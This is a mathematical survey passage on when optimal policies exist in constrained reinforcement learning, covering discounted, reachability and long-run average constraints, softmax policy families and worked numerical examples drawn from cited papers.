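In a finite discounted problem that allows all history-dependent policies, the set of policies is always compact. A policy assigns action probabilities to each finite history, and there are countably many such histories. From any sequence of policies, we can pick a subsequence along which the action probabilities after the first history converge, then a further subsequence for the second history, and so on. Taking the first policy from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on gives a sequence that converges after every history, and its limit is also a policy. The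 probability of any finite history converges too, because it is a product of finitely many action and transition probabilities.

The return is even continuous in this case. Steps from time $N$ onwards contribute at most $\gamma^N r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ under any policy. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, the steps after the first hundred add less than 0.0003. The first $N$ steps therefore determine the return up to an error that we can make as small as we like, for all policies at once, by choosing $N$ large enough.

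Only the safe set remains to be checked, so the argument also covers constraints that occupancy measures cannot express, such as an almost-sure limit $d$ on total discounted cost. Let $C_N$ be the discounted cost of the first $N$ steps, and suppose that safe policies $\pi_n$ converge to $\pi$. For every $N$, the event $C_N > d$ has probability zero under each $\pi_n$. It depends on only finitely many steps, so it also has probability zero under $\pi$. Because costs are non-negative, any trajectory whose total cost exceeds $d$ exceeds it after finitely many steps. The total cost under $\pi$ is therefore at most $d$ with probability one, so $\pi$ is safe.

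By the same reasoning, an optimal safe policy exists when rewards and costs have different discount factors, or when the constraint is a non-strict limit on the variance of the discounted return. That policy may not be stationary, as with the fixed timetable for the almost-sure limit of 5.

### Infinite state and action spaces

With infinitely many actions, compactness can fail even with one state. If an agent chooses a number from the open interval $(0,1)$ at every step and receives it as a reward, the supremum of its returns is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. No policy attains this supremum, because that would require choosing 1 at every step, and 1 isn't an available action.

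The main theorem of Feinberg and colleagues gives conditions that rule out such gaps when states and actions lie in Borel spaces, a broad class that includes finite sets, intervals and Euclidean space. They write each constraint as a lower limit on a reward, so a cost $c_i$ in the notation used here is a reward of $-c_i$ in theirs. Assume that some safe policy has a return above $-\infty$. The theorem then proves that a stationary optimal safe policy exists under these conditions:

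- The set of available actions in each state is compact.
- The transition probabilities are weakly or setwise continuous.
- The reward is upper semicontinuous and the costs are lower semicontinuous.
- Some function $w(s) \ge 1$ satisfies $r(s,a) \le w(s)$ and $-c_i(s,a) \le w(s)$ everywhere, and large values of $w$ contribute little under every policy, in the sense defined below.

Weak continuity means that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state varies continuously with the current state and action. Setwise continuity means that, from each fixed state, the probability of landing in any given set varies continuously with the action. A robot that moves from position $s$ to exactly $s+a$ satisfies weak but not setwise continuity, because even a tiny change in $a$ moves all the probability from one point to another. Adding random noise with a continuous density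 to the robot's movement gives both.

With weak continuity, rewards and costs must be semicontinuous in the state and action together, and an action available along a converging sequence of states must remain available at the limit. With setwise continuity, semicontinuity in the action is enough, so rewards may be discontinuous in the state.

The requirement on $w$ has two parts:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\Big[\sum_{t \ge n} \gamma^t w(s_t)\Big] = 0, \qquad \lim_{\ell\to\infty}\ \sup_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\big[w(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{w(s_t) \ge \ell\}\big] = 0 \ \text{ for each } t.$$

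The left equation makes the distant future negligible, uniformly over policies. The right equation is a uniform integrability condition, which prevents policies from getting a fixed share of their expected reward from payoffs that become ever rarer and larger. If rewards are bounded above and costs are bounded below, a constant $w$ satisfies both.

For unbounded rewards, the left-hand equation holds if the expected value of $w$ is finite at the start and never grows by more than a factor $\kappa$ per step, where $\gamma\kappa < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this allows growth of up to about 11% per step. In an economic example from Feinberg and colleagues, an agent consumes part of a resource stock and the rest grows with random shocks. Neither the stock nor the reward has an upper bound, but for any discount factor below 1, $w(s) = s + k$ grows slowly enough if the constant $k$ is large enough.

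To prove that the return is upper semicontinuous, Feinberg and colleagues first cap positive rewards at $\ell$ and stop the sum after $N$ steps. The truncated return is upper semicontinuous by standard results. The two conditions on $w$ make the truncation error uniformly small over all policies, and a uniform limit of upper semicontinuous functions is upper semicontinuous. Negative rewards need no such condition, because adding non-positive terms can only lower the sum, and a decreasing limit of upper semicontinuous functions is also upper semicontinuous.

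Without discounting, rewards in the distant future can still matter. Dufour and Genadot (2019), in *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes*, study undiscounted total rewards under assumptions that include continuity, compact action sets and a Slater condition, which requires a policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. They prove that stationary policies have the same supremum as all policies, and that a stationary policy attains it if a related convex program has a solution.

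### From memory to stationary and deterministic policies

Feinberg and colleagues first find an optimal policy among all history-dependent policies. They then normalise its occupancy measure, as in the finite case, to obtain a stationary policy with the same return and costs. They can't apply the compactness argument directly to stationary policies because, in infinite state spaces, a sequence of stationary policies may converge to one that depends on history.

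For example, suppose the agent in the one-state example also sees a number $u$, uniform on $[0,1]$, that stays fixed. Let policy $f_n$ go fast if the $n$th binary digit of $u$ is 1 and slow otherwise. Each $f_n$ is stationary, and on a given trajectory it goes either always fast or always slow. As $n$ grows, the digit depends on finer and finer details of $u$, and the trajectory distributions converge to those of an agent that tosses one fair coin at the start and repeats the resulting action forever, which requires remembering the toss. Normalising that agent's occupancy measure gives a stationary policy that tosses a new coin at every step and has the same expected return and expected cost, both 5.

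A stationary policy may still have to randomise to be optimal, unless the problem is atomless, meaning that no single state has positive probability at the start or after any action. Feinberg and colleagues prove that atomless problems have deterministic stationary optimal policies, under the slightly stronger assumptions that $w$ bounds the absolute values of the rewards and costs and that the growth condition $\gamma\kappa < 1$ holds. For example, suppose the number $u$ in the last example changes at every step, with each new value uniform on $[0,1]$. An agent that goes fast whenever $u < \tfrac12$ follows a deterministic rule, but the rule has the same effect as flipping a coin at each step, so its expected return and cost are both 5.

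A machine-repair problem in the same paper also fits these conditions. The state is the machine's wear, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (broken), and the action is the amount of repair, also from 0 to 1. The company minimises expected discounted repair costs while keeping the expected discounted sum of wear within a limit. If the initial wear has an atomless distribution and the next wear level has a density that is continuous in the amount of repair, there is an optimal policy that sets the repair as a deterministic function of the current wear.

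This corollary uses a theorem from Feinberg and Piunovskiy's *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018). The theorem shows that in an atomless discounted problem, every policy has a deterministic stationary counterpart with the same expected return and costs, without any continuity assumptions. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, drop the atomless assumption but allow some randomisation. For a return and $M$ costs, they match the expected values of any policy with a stationary policy that randomises among at most $M+2$ deterministic stationary policies. Feinberg and colleagues show that an optimal policy needs only $M+1$ under the assumptions of their main theorem.

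The matching theorems show that restricting to simpler policies doesn't change the set of achievable returns and costs. If some policy is optimal, a simpler one is too, but the theorems don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

### Rare, very large rewards

Feinberg and colleagues also give an example in which no optimal policy exists because the uniform integrability condition fails. The example has no constraint, so the failure comes entirely from the return.

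The agent makes one choice, from the actions $0$ and $\tfrac1n$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. Action $\tfrac1n$ leads with probability $\tfrac1n$ to a state that pays $n$, and otherwise to a state that pays 1. Action 0 always leads to the state that pays 1. The payment comes one step after the choice, and nothing more happens after that. The return from action $\tfrac1n$ is therefore

$$\gamma\Big(\tfrac1n \cdot n + \big(1 - \tfrac1n\big)\cdot 1\Big) = \gamma\Big(2 - \tfrac1n\Big).$$

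For $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 1.35 for $n=2$, 1.71 for $n=10$ and 1.791 for $n=100$. The supremum is $2\gamma = 1.8$, but every action and every random mixture of actions returns less.

The set of actions is compact, because the actions $\tfrac1n$ converge to action 0, which is available. The transition probabilities are also continuous, since the chance of the large payment goes to zero. But action 0 returns only $\gamma = 0.9$. The large payment contributes 1 to the expected payment for every $n$, but nothing at action 0. So the return drops at the limit and is not upper semicontinuous.

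If the probability of the large payment is $1/2^n$ instead of $1/n$, the return is $\gamma\,(1 + (n-1)/2^n)$. The probability now shrinks faster than the payment grows, so the payment's contribution to the return tends to zero as $n$ increases. The supremum is $5\gamma/4$, or 1.125 for $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent attains it by choosing $n=2$ or $n=3$.

Very large costs are less of a problem than very large rewards. If the payments in the original example were costs, the expected cost would fall from nearly 1.8 to 0.9 at the limit, so the limit of safe policies would still be safe. More generally, unbounded costs do not stop the safe set from being closed if they are non-negative and lower semicontinuous. But a constraint that sets a minimum for an unbounded score can fail in the same way as the return. If the payments were a safety score that had to average at least 1.7, every choice $n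 \ge 10$ would be safe, but their limit, action 0, would not.

### Strict limits

The simplest safe set that isn't closed comes from a strict inequality. In the one-state example, policies are safe if their expected cost is below 5, but a sequence of them can converge to a policy whose expected cost is exactly 5, which is unsafe.

A best safe policy can exist even when the limit is strict. In a finite discounted problem with one constraint $J_c(\pi) < d$, some safe policy attains the supremum if and only if some unconstrained optimal policy satisfies the constraint. The "if" part is immediate. The converse follows from the earlier mixing argument of *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Every safe policy has $J_c(\pi)$ strictly below $d$, so mixing can improve any safe policy that returns less than the unconstrained optimum.

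The policy that goes fast with probability 0.49 has a cost and a return of 4.9. Mixing in "always fast" with weight 0.01 raises both to 4.951, and a small enough weight improves any other safe policy while keeping it safe. In this example, a limit of "less than 10" also leaves no best policy, whereas "less than 11" makes "always fast" safe and therefore optimal.

Changing "at most" to "less than" in the cost constraint usually leaves the optimal safe value itself unchanged. If some policy costs strictly less than the budget, mixing a little of it into an optimal policy for the non-strict problem gives a strictly safe policy with almost the same return. Without such a policy, the value can change. In the one-state example with a budget of 0, always going slow is optimal for the non-strict problem and gives a value of 0, but no policy costs less than 0, so the strict problem has value $-\infty$.

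An engineer who needs a strict limit can set a slightly lower non-strict one. For example, requiring a cost of at most 4.99 guarantees a cost below 5, and an optimal policy exists under this limit, with return 4.99.

### Reaching a target with no deadline

*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) shows that an optimal policy may not exist in finite MDPs where the agent must maximise its probability of eventually reaching a target set and, subject to that, minimise its expected discounted cost. Changing an inequality sign doesn't fix the problem under this kind of constraint.

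Their example has two states. In the starting state, the agent can wait at no cost or cross to the target at a cost of 1. It must reach the target with probability one. If it crosses with probability $p > 0$ at each step, it is certain to arrive eventually. Its expected discounted cost $J$ satisfies $J = p + (1-p)\gamma J$, so

$$J = \frac{p}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ the costs are:

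| Chance of crossing at each step | Average number of steps, including the crossing | Expected discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.526 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.092 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | never crosses | 0 |

The policies in the first three rows are safe, and the one in the last row is unsafe. The infimum of the safe costs is 0, but no safe policy achieves it, because any policy with a positive probability of crossing has a positive expected cost. As the chance of crossing shrinks, the probability of crossing within any fixed number of steps goes to zero, so the limit policy waits forever.

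Memory doesn't make the infimum attainable, because an agent that waits exactly $N$ steps and then crosses incurs a cost of $\gamma^N$, which is about 0.0097 for $N = 44$, and could always lower it by waiting one more step. An agent restricted to stationary deterministic policies has two options, and only crossing at once is safe. That policy is optimal in its class, with a cost of 1. Enlarging the class lowers the infimum from 1 to 0, but no safe policy attains it.

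Adding a cost for waiting isn't always enough to fix this. Savas and colleagues point out that with a waiting cost of 0.1 per step, there is still no optimal policy if the discount factor is small. A short calculation puts the threshold at $\gamma = 0.9$. Waiting forever costs $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than the crossing cost of 1 if $\gamma < 0.9$, so each further delay lowers the total cost and no optimal policy exists. At $\gamma = 0.9$ all crossing times cost the same, and above 0.9 it is best to cross at once.

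### Testing for an optimal policy and building a near-optimal one

For any finite problem of this kind, Savas and colleagues give an efficient test of whether an optimal policy exists:

1. Compute the highest probability of reaching the target from each state, and remove every action that lowers it.
2. Find the lowest discounted cost in the remaining MDP, ignoring the target, and keep only the actions that can be part of a cost-minimising policy.
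3. Compute the highest probability of reaching the target with these actions. An optimal policy exists if and only if it equals the original highest probability from the starting state.

The test works because the infimum of the cost over safe policies equals the lowest cost found in step 2. An optimal safe policy would therefore have to minimise the cost over all policies, safe or not. Step 3 checks whether any cost-minimising policy also reaches the target often enough.

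In the crossing example with free waiting, step 1 removes nothing, because an agent that waits once can still cross later. Step 2 keeps only waiting, which has the lowest cost, 0. Waiting never reaches the target, so step 3 gives probability 0 instead of 1, and there is no optimal policy. With a waiting cost of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, waiting once and then crossing costs $0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05$, while crossing at once costs 1, so step 2 keeps only crossing, which is optimal.

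If the test fails, the agent can still get arbitrarily close to the infimum. Savas and colleagues take a cost-minimising policy from step 2 and change it slightly so that it chooses each action left after step 1 with at least a small positive probability. The agent then can't stay forever among the states from which the target is still reachable, and it reaches the target with the highest possible probability. The extra cost goes to zero as the change gets smaller, and their paper gives an explicit bound. In the crossing example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a crossing probability of 0.001 gives a cost within 0.01 of the infimum.

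The resulting policy is stationary, safe and near-optimal for the stated problem, but it may be poor in practice because it takes 1,000 steps on average to arrive (third row of the table). Discounting makes a cost count for less the later it occurs, which favors delay. A designer who cares about arrival times therefore has to add a deadline or a large enough waiting cost.

Restricting the agent to stationary deterministic policies guarantees that an optimal one exists, but finding it is hard. Savas and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a policy can meet a given cost threshold is NP-complete. Like the earlier hardness proofs, theirs relies on routes that visit every vertex of a graph once. The agent incurs a cost only on arrival, and that cost is lower the later it arrives, so such a route would have the lowest possible cost.

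*Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also combines a discounted objective with a task that the agent must complete with probability one. The task is written in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "visit A, then keep returning to B". The method searches among stationary deterministic policies on an enlarged state space that records progress on the task. There are finitely many of these policies, so a best one exists if any of them completes the task. But as the crossing example shows, policies outside this class may do better, and there may be no best one among them.

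### Why avoiding is different from reaching

In a finite problem, requiring a policy to avoid a set with at least a given probability always gives a closed safe set, but requiring it to reach a set with at least a given probability may not.

Let $R_N(\pi)$ be the probability that $\pi$ reaches the set within $N$ steps, and $R(\pi)$ the probability that it ever does. Suppose that $\pi_n$ converges to $\pi$. Reaching the set within $N$ steps depends on a finite stretch of the trajectory, so for each $N$,

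$$R_N(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} R_N(\pi_n) \le \liminf_{n\to\infty} R(\pi_n).$$

Letting $N$ grow gives $R(\pi) \le \liminf_n R(\pi_n)$, so $R$ is lower semicontinuous. The probability of reaching the set therefore cannot jump up at a limit of policies, but it may drop, because the agent may arrive later and later under $\pi_n$ as $n$ grows and never arrive under $\pi$. If every $\pi_n$ reaches a failure set with probability at most 0.1, so does $\pi$. But $\pi$ may reach a target with probability 0 even if every $\pi_n$ reaches it with probability at least 0.9, as in the crossing example.

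With a deadline, the requirement to reach a target is also closed, because $R_N$ is continuous. If the agent in the crossing example must cross after at most 44 waiting steps, the best policy waits 44 steps and then crosses. An electric van that must reach the depot before its battery runs out has such a deadline if waiting also drains the battery.

For finite discounted problems, the common constraints compare as follows:

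| Constraint | Is the safe set always closed? |
|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost at most $d$ | Yes |
| Expected discounted cost less than $d$ | No |
| Total discounted cost at most $d$ almost surely | Yes |
| Probability of ever reaching a failure set at most $\delta$ | Yes |
| Probability of reaching a target within $N$ steps at least $q$ | Yes |
| Probability of ever reaching a target at least $q$ | No |

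Long-run averages need separate treatment, because they don't depend on any finite stretch of the trajectory.

By the compactness argument, a finite discounted problem with a limit on the probability of failure has an optimal safe policy whenever a safe policy exists. The optimal policy may have to depend on time. Suppose that each fast step earns 1 but leads to permanent failure, with no further reward, with probability 0.1, while slow steps earn nothing and carry no risk. The probability of failure must be at most 0.19. Any stationary policy that sometimes goes fast eventually fails with probability one, so the only safe stationary policy always goes slow and returns 0. An agent that goes fast twice and then slow forever fails with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it returns $1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.81$, which is optimal because it takes all the allowed risk as early as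 possible. Normalising this policy's discounted occupancy measure gives a stationary policy with the same return but a different failure probability, because the failure probability is not discounted.

An optimal policy can exist even when the set of safe policies isn't closed. Savas and colleagues note that in a finite MDP some policy always attains the highest probability of reaching a target, even though this probability can drop at the limit of a sequence of policies. They also note that earlier work guarantees an optimal policy for problems with a reachability constraint and undiscounted cost. In the crossing example, the undiscounted cost is 1 for every policy with a positive chance of crossing, so delay brings no benefit and all of these policies are optimal.

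The problem in the crossing example is that discounting the cost makes delay worthwhile, while the constraint ignores delay. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) studies problems with no discounting in the objective or the constraint. The agent maximises the probability of returning to one set of states again and again, while keeping the probability of doing so for another set above a threshold. If a safe policy exists, some random choice between two stationary policies is optimal. Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy (2016), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, prove that a stationary optimal policy exists when the objective and constraints are all undiscounted totals of non-negative costs. They assume semicontinuity and a solution of finite cost, but the process doesn't have to end.

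### Softmax policies and other incomplete classes

Reinforcement learning programs usually search a family of policies with adjustable parameters, and this family may leave out its own limits. The standard example is the softmax family, which gives each state-action pair a real number $\theta_{s,a}$ and sets

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_{s,b}}}.$$

When there is more than one action, a softmax policy is never deterministic, because it gives every action positive probability. If an unconstrained problem has a unique optimal policy and that policy is deterministic, softmax policies can therefore approach it but never equal it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes the optimum as reached by sending the parameters to infinity, and *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that the optimisation problem over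 $\theta$ generally has no solution.

Without constraints, restricting to softmax policies doesn't change the supremum, because they can approximate any deterministic policy as closely as we like. *Structure Matters* (2024) uses this fact to show that the softmax family has no approximation error in problems with finitely many steps.

With constraints, whether the supremum is attained depends on the budget. In the one-state example, let $\theta$ be the parameter for fast minus the parameter for slow, so the agent goes fast with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$.

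| Budget | Best safe policy | Value over all policies | Value over softmax policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always slow | 0 | $-\infty$ (none is safe) |
| 5 | Fast half the time | 5 | 5, attained at $\theta = 0$ |
| 10 | Always fast | 10 | 10, not attained |

At a budget of 10, $\theta = 5$ gives a return of about 9.933 and $\theta = 10$ gives about 9.9995. At a budget of 0, restricting to softmax policies changes the value itself, because every softmax policy sometimes goes fast and is therefore unsafe. The same happens whenever a safe agent must never take some available action. In a finite discounted problem with expected-cost constraints, the Slater condition prevents this change in value. Mixing an optimal policy with a little of a policy that stays strictly under every budget leaves some of each budget unused, and a further small change can then make every action probability positive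 without breaking a constraint.

Softmax policies can fail to attain the supremum even in constrained problems, where optimal policies often randomise. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) notes that the optimal policy can be deterministic if no constraint is active, meaning the agent doesn't use up any budget. But even with an active constraint, an optimal policy may have to be deterministic in most states. In the earlier three-job example, the only optimal policy always accepts job 1, accepts job 2 with probability 0.8 and never accepts job 3. Softmax policies can get arbitrarily close to its return of 13.8 but can't reach it.

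Learning also slows down near a deterministic policy. In the one-state example, the derivative of the return with respect to $\theta$ is $10\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of going fast. It falls from 2.5 at $\theta = 0$ to about 0.0005 at $\theta = 10$. For general softmax families, *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* proves the related result that a non-degeneracy condition its convergence analysis relies on fails as the policy becomes deterministic.

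One remedy is to use the action probabilities themselves as the parameters, which includes the deterministic policies and makes the class closed. Requiring every action to have at least some small probability also gives a closed class, but it lowers the value. In the one-state example with a budget of 10, a minimum probability of 0.01 reduces the best return to 9.9. A third option, which both *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* and *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* consider, is to penalise nearly deterministic policies, which slightly changes the objective.

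A family of neural-network policies may leave out more than its deterministic limits. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) uses the compactness of occupancy measures to prove that its constrained problem has a stationary optimal policy, even with continuous states. The proof does not restrict policies to a parameterised family, so the optimal policy may lie outside the family that the algorithm searches. If it also lies outside that family's closure, the best return the algorithm can approach may be strictly below $V_{\text{safe}}$, however long it trains.

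## Does an optimal safe policy exist for long-run averages?

When there are finitely many states and actions, and safety means keeping expected long-run average costs within limits, an optimal safe policy exists whenever any safe policy does, but it may need memory. Stationary policies may attain the optimal safe value, approach it without attaining it, or fall short of it by a fixed amount, depending on which states the agent can travel between.

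### Average reward and average cost

A discounted return gives most weight to the early steps. For a queue or a power plant that runs for years, the average per step is often a better measure:

$$g_r(\pi) = \liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac1T\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\Big[\sum_{t<T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad g_c(\pi) = \limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac1T\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\Big[\sum_{t<T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A policy is safe if $g_c(\pi) \le d$. Using the lower limit for rewards and the upper limit for costs is the cautious choice when the averages do not converge. For example, an agent might alternate between two states, spending 1 step in the first, 2 in the second, 4 in the first, 8 in the second, and so on. The share of time it has spent in the first state keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the averages always converge.

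In the one-state example with a limit of $\tfrac12$ on the average cost, going fast with probability $\tfrac12$ at each step is optimal and has average reward $\tfrac12$. Going fast for the first million steps, and then with probability $\tfrac12$ at each later step, gives the same averages. Two policies can agree for a million steps and have completely different averages, so the compactness argument from the last section doesn't apply directly.

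### Unichain, weakly communicating and multichain problems

Under a fixed stationary policy, some states may be transient, meaning that the agent eventually leaves them for good. The other states form one or more recurrent classes. Once the agent enters a recurrent class, it never leaves and keeps returning to every state in it. Only the recurrent classes affect the averages. Problems differ in how many such classes a policy can create:

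- In a unichain problem, every stationary deterministic policy has exactly one recurrent class. An example is a machine that always wears out in the end and then has to be replaced by a new one.
- In a weakly communicating problem, the agent can get from any state to any other by choosing suitable actions, apart from states that are transient under every policy. An example is a robot in a building where every door opens both ways. The robot may also choose to stay in one room forever, so some policies have several recurrent classes.
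- A multichain problem may have any structure, including one-way doors.

Every unichain problem is weakly communicating. Writers use "multichain" differently. Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, apply it to every problem that isn't unichain, which would include the robot's building. According to Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, a computer can easily check whether the agent can get from every state to every other, but checking whether a problem is unichain is NP-complete.

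### Why the linear program works for unichain problems

Let $x(s,a)$ now be the long-run fraction of steps on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Multiplying the discounted flow equations by $1-\gamma$ and letting $\gamma$ tend to 1 removes the starting distribution and leaves

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \ \text{ for each } s, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \qquad x \ge 0.$$

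In the long run, the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The state-action frequencies that satisfy this condition form a polytope $X$. The linear program over $X$ has an objective and cost limits of the same form as in the discounted case.

No safe policy of any kind can have an average reward above the value of this program. For a safe policy $\pi$, let $x_T$ be its expected frequencies over the first $T$ steps. The agent's entries to and exits from a state differ in number by at most one, so $x_T$ violates each flow equation by at most $1/T$. Some subsequence of the $x_T$ therefore converges to a point of $X$. This point satisfies the cost constraints because the limit superior of each of the policy's average costs does, and the point's reward is at least $g_r(\pi)$.

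In a unichain problem, a stationary policy attains this bound. Normalising an optimal $x^*$ in each state, as in the discounted case, gives such a policy. The state frequencies in $x^*$ are a stationary distribution of the policy, meaning that if the agent's state has this distribution at one step, it has the same distribution at the next. The policy has a single recurrent class, because if it had two, fixing one of its actions in each state would give a deterministic policy with at least two, which is impossible in a unichain problem. A finite Markov chain with a single recurrent class has only one stationary distribution, and its long-run frequencies equal that distribution from every starting state. The policy's frequencies are therefore $x^*$. Atia and colleagues note that the policy needs at most one extra action per constraint, as under discounting.

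With several recurrent classes, there are many stationary distributions, and the starting state and early moves determine which one describes the agent's long-run behavior, so the last step of the proof fails.

### A two-state problem with no best stationary policy

The following example is adapted from Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, who based theirs on one by Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*. The agent starts in state 1 and at each step either stays where it is or switches to the other state. Staying in state 1 earns a reward of 1, staying in state 2 earns a utility of 1, and switching earns nothing. Utility is a safety score, and its long-run average must be at least $\tfrac12$. (Equivalently, a cost of 1 minus the utility must average at most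 $\tfrac12$.)

A stationary policy leaves state 1 with some probability $\alpha$ and state 2 with some probability $\beta$. If both are positive, the agent spends a fraction $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of its time in state 1, so

$$\text{average reward} = \frac{\beta(1-\alpha)}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{average utility} = \frac{\alpha(1-\beta)}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

For a given $\alpha$, raising $\beta$ increases the reward and lowers the utility, so the best safe $\beta$ makes the utility exactly $\tfrac12$. This gives $\beta = \alpha/(1+2\alpha)$ and an average reward of $\tfrac12 - \alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

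| Chance of leaving state 1 | Chance of leaving state 2 | Average reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.409 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.490 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.000998 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| 0 | any | 1 | 0 (unsafe) |

The supremum over safe stationary policies is $\tfrac12$, but none of them attains it. A step earns nothing if the agent switches states, and otherwise earns one unit of either reward or utility. The average reward and average utility therefore add up to 1 minus the fraction of steps spent switching. For a safe policy to have average reward $\tfrac12$, that fraction would have to be zero. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both positive, the fraction is $2\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta) > 0$. If $\alpha = 0$, the agent never leaves state 1 and its average utility is 0. If $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta = 0$, the agent eventually stays in state 2 forever and its average reward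 is 0.

The linear program has the solution "stay in state 1 half the time and in state 2 the other half". Normalising it gives the policy that always stays, which is unsafe from state 1. The policies in the table converge to one that never leaves state 1, and the utility drops from $\tfrac12$ to 0 at the limit, so the set of safe policies isn't closed.

A near-optimal stationary policy also takes a long time to meet the constraint. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the agent stays in state 1 for 1,000 steps on average before leaving, and its expected average utility over the first 100 steps is only about 0.05.

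Using a discount factor close to 1 doesn't fix the problem. Suppose the discounted utility, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, must be at least $\tfrac12$. The best stationary policy then leaves state 1 with probability $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this probability is about 0.0101, and the discounted return, also multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is about 0.495. But the agent eventually moves to state 2 and stays there, so the policy's long-run average reward is 0.

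### Attaining the value with memory

A policy with memory can attain the supremum by flipping a fair coin at the start. On heads the agent stays in state 1 forever, and on tails it moves to state 2 and stays there. It switches at most once, so its expected average reward and utility are both $\tfrac12$. The agent needs to remember only whether the first step has passed, because its current state records the result of the coin toss.

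This policy meets the constraint only in expectation, since half of its trajectories have an average utility of 0. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a deterministic alternative in which the agent alternates between the states, staying for 1 step, then 2, then 3 and so on. It switches about 1,400 times in the first million steps, which is 0.14% of the steps, and this percentage tends to zero. The policy produces a single trajectory, on which the average reward and average utility both converge to $\tfrac12$.

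The same is possible in every finite weakly communicating problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that for each point of $X$ and each starting state, some policy has actual frequencies that converge to that point with probability one. Under this policy, the probability that the frequencies after $t$ steps are further than $\varepsilon$ from the target is at most $c_0 e^{-c_1 \varepsilon^2 t}$ for positive constants $c_0$ and $c_1$. Applying the theorem to an optimal point of the linear program gives an optimal safe policy. The theorem also implies that requiring the average cost to stay within budget on almost every trajectory doesn't lower the value in these problems.

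The stronger guarantee needs more memory. An agent with finite memory either settles in one state or keeps switching between states on a fixed fraction of steps, so its average reward and average utility cannot both be $\tfrac12$ on any trajectory. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) prove in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* that constraints on the averages along single trajectories can require infinite memory, although stationary randomised policies can come arbitrarily close.

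### The missing edge of the polytope

For the two-state example, we can plot each point of $X$ with its average reward on the horizontal axis and its average utility on the vertical axis. The polytope is then a triangle with corners $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, which correspond to staying in state 1, settling in state 2 and switching at every step. Stationary policies that start in state 1 reach every point of the triangle except those strictly between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the optimum, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, is one of these missing points.

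If the required average utility is $b$ instead of $\tfrac12$, the optimal safe value is $1-b$. A stationary policy attains this value when $b=0$ or $b=1$, where the optimum is a corner, but no stationary policy attains it when $0<b<1$.

Yu and colleagues prove that the picture is similar for every finite weakly communicating problem. Let $\widehat X$ be the set of occupancy measures that stationary policies achieve from a given starting state. It lies inside $X$ and contains two parts of it:

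- **The relative interior**, which is $X$ without its boundary. A measure there gives positive frequency to every state-action pair that has positive frequency anywhere in $X$. The normalised policy therefore links all the states that the agent can keep visiting into a single recurrent class, and the unichain argument applies.
- **The extreme points.** Each comes from a deterministic policy that travels to one recurrent class and stays there.

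Other boundary points may be missing. Mannor and Tsitsiklis had stated this description without a detailed proof. Since $\widehat X$ may not be convex, optimising over it directly is not a linear program.

For a single constraint, the supremum over safe stationary policies still equals the value of the linear program over $X$. Let $x^*$ be an optimal point of the program. If some point $\bar x$ in the relative interior of $X$ satisfies the constraint strictly, then for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 the mixture $(1-\theta)x^* + \theta\bar x$ also satisfies it strictly and lies in the relative interior. Stationary policies therefore achieve these mixtures, and their rewards approach the optimum as $\theta \to 0$. If there is no such $\bar x$, every feasible point satisfies the constraint with equality, and the feasible points form a face of $X$. The program then has an optimum at a corner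 of that face, which is also a corner of $X$, and a deterministic policy attains it.

With two constraints, there may be no safe stationary policy even when other safe policies exist. If the two-state problem also required an average reward of at least $\tfrac12$, the only point of $X$ that satisfied both constraints would be $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The policy that flips a coin at the start would attain this point, but no stationary policy would.

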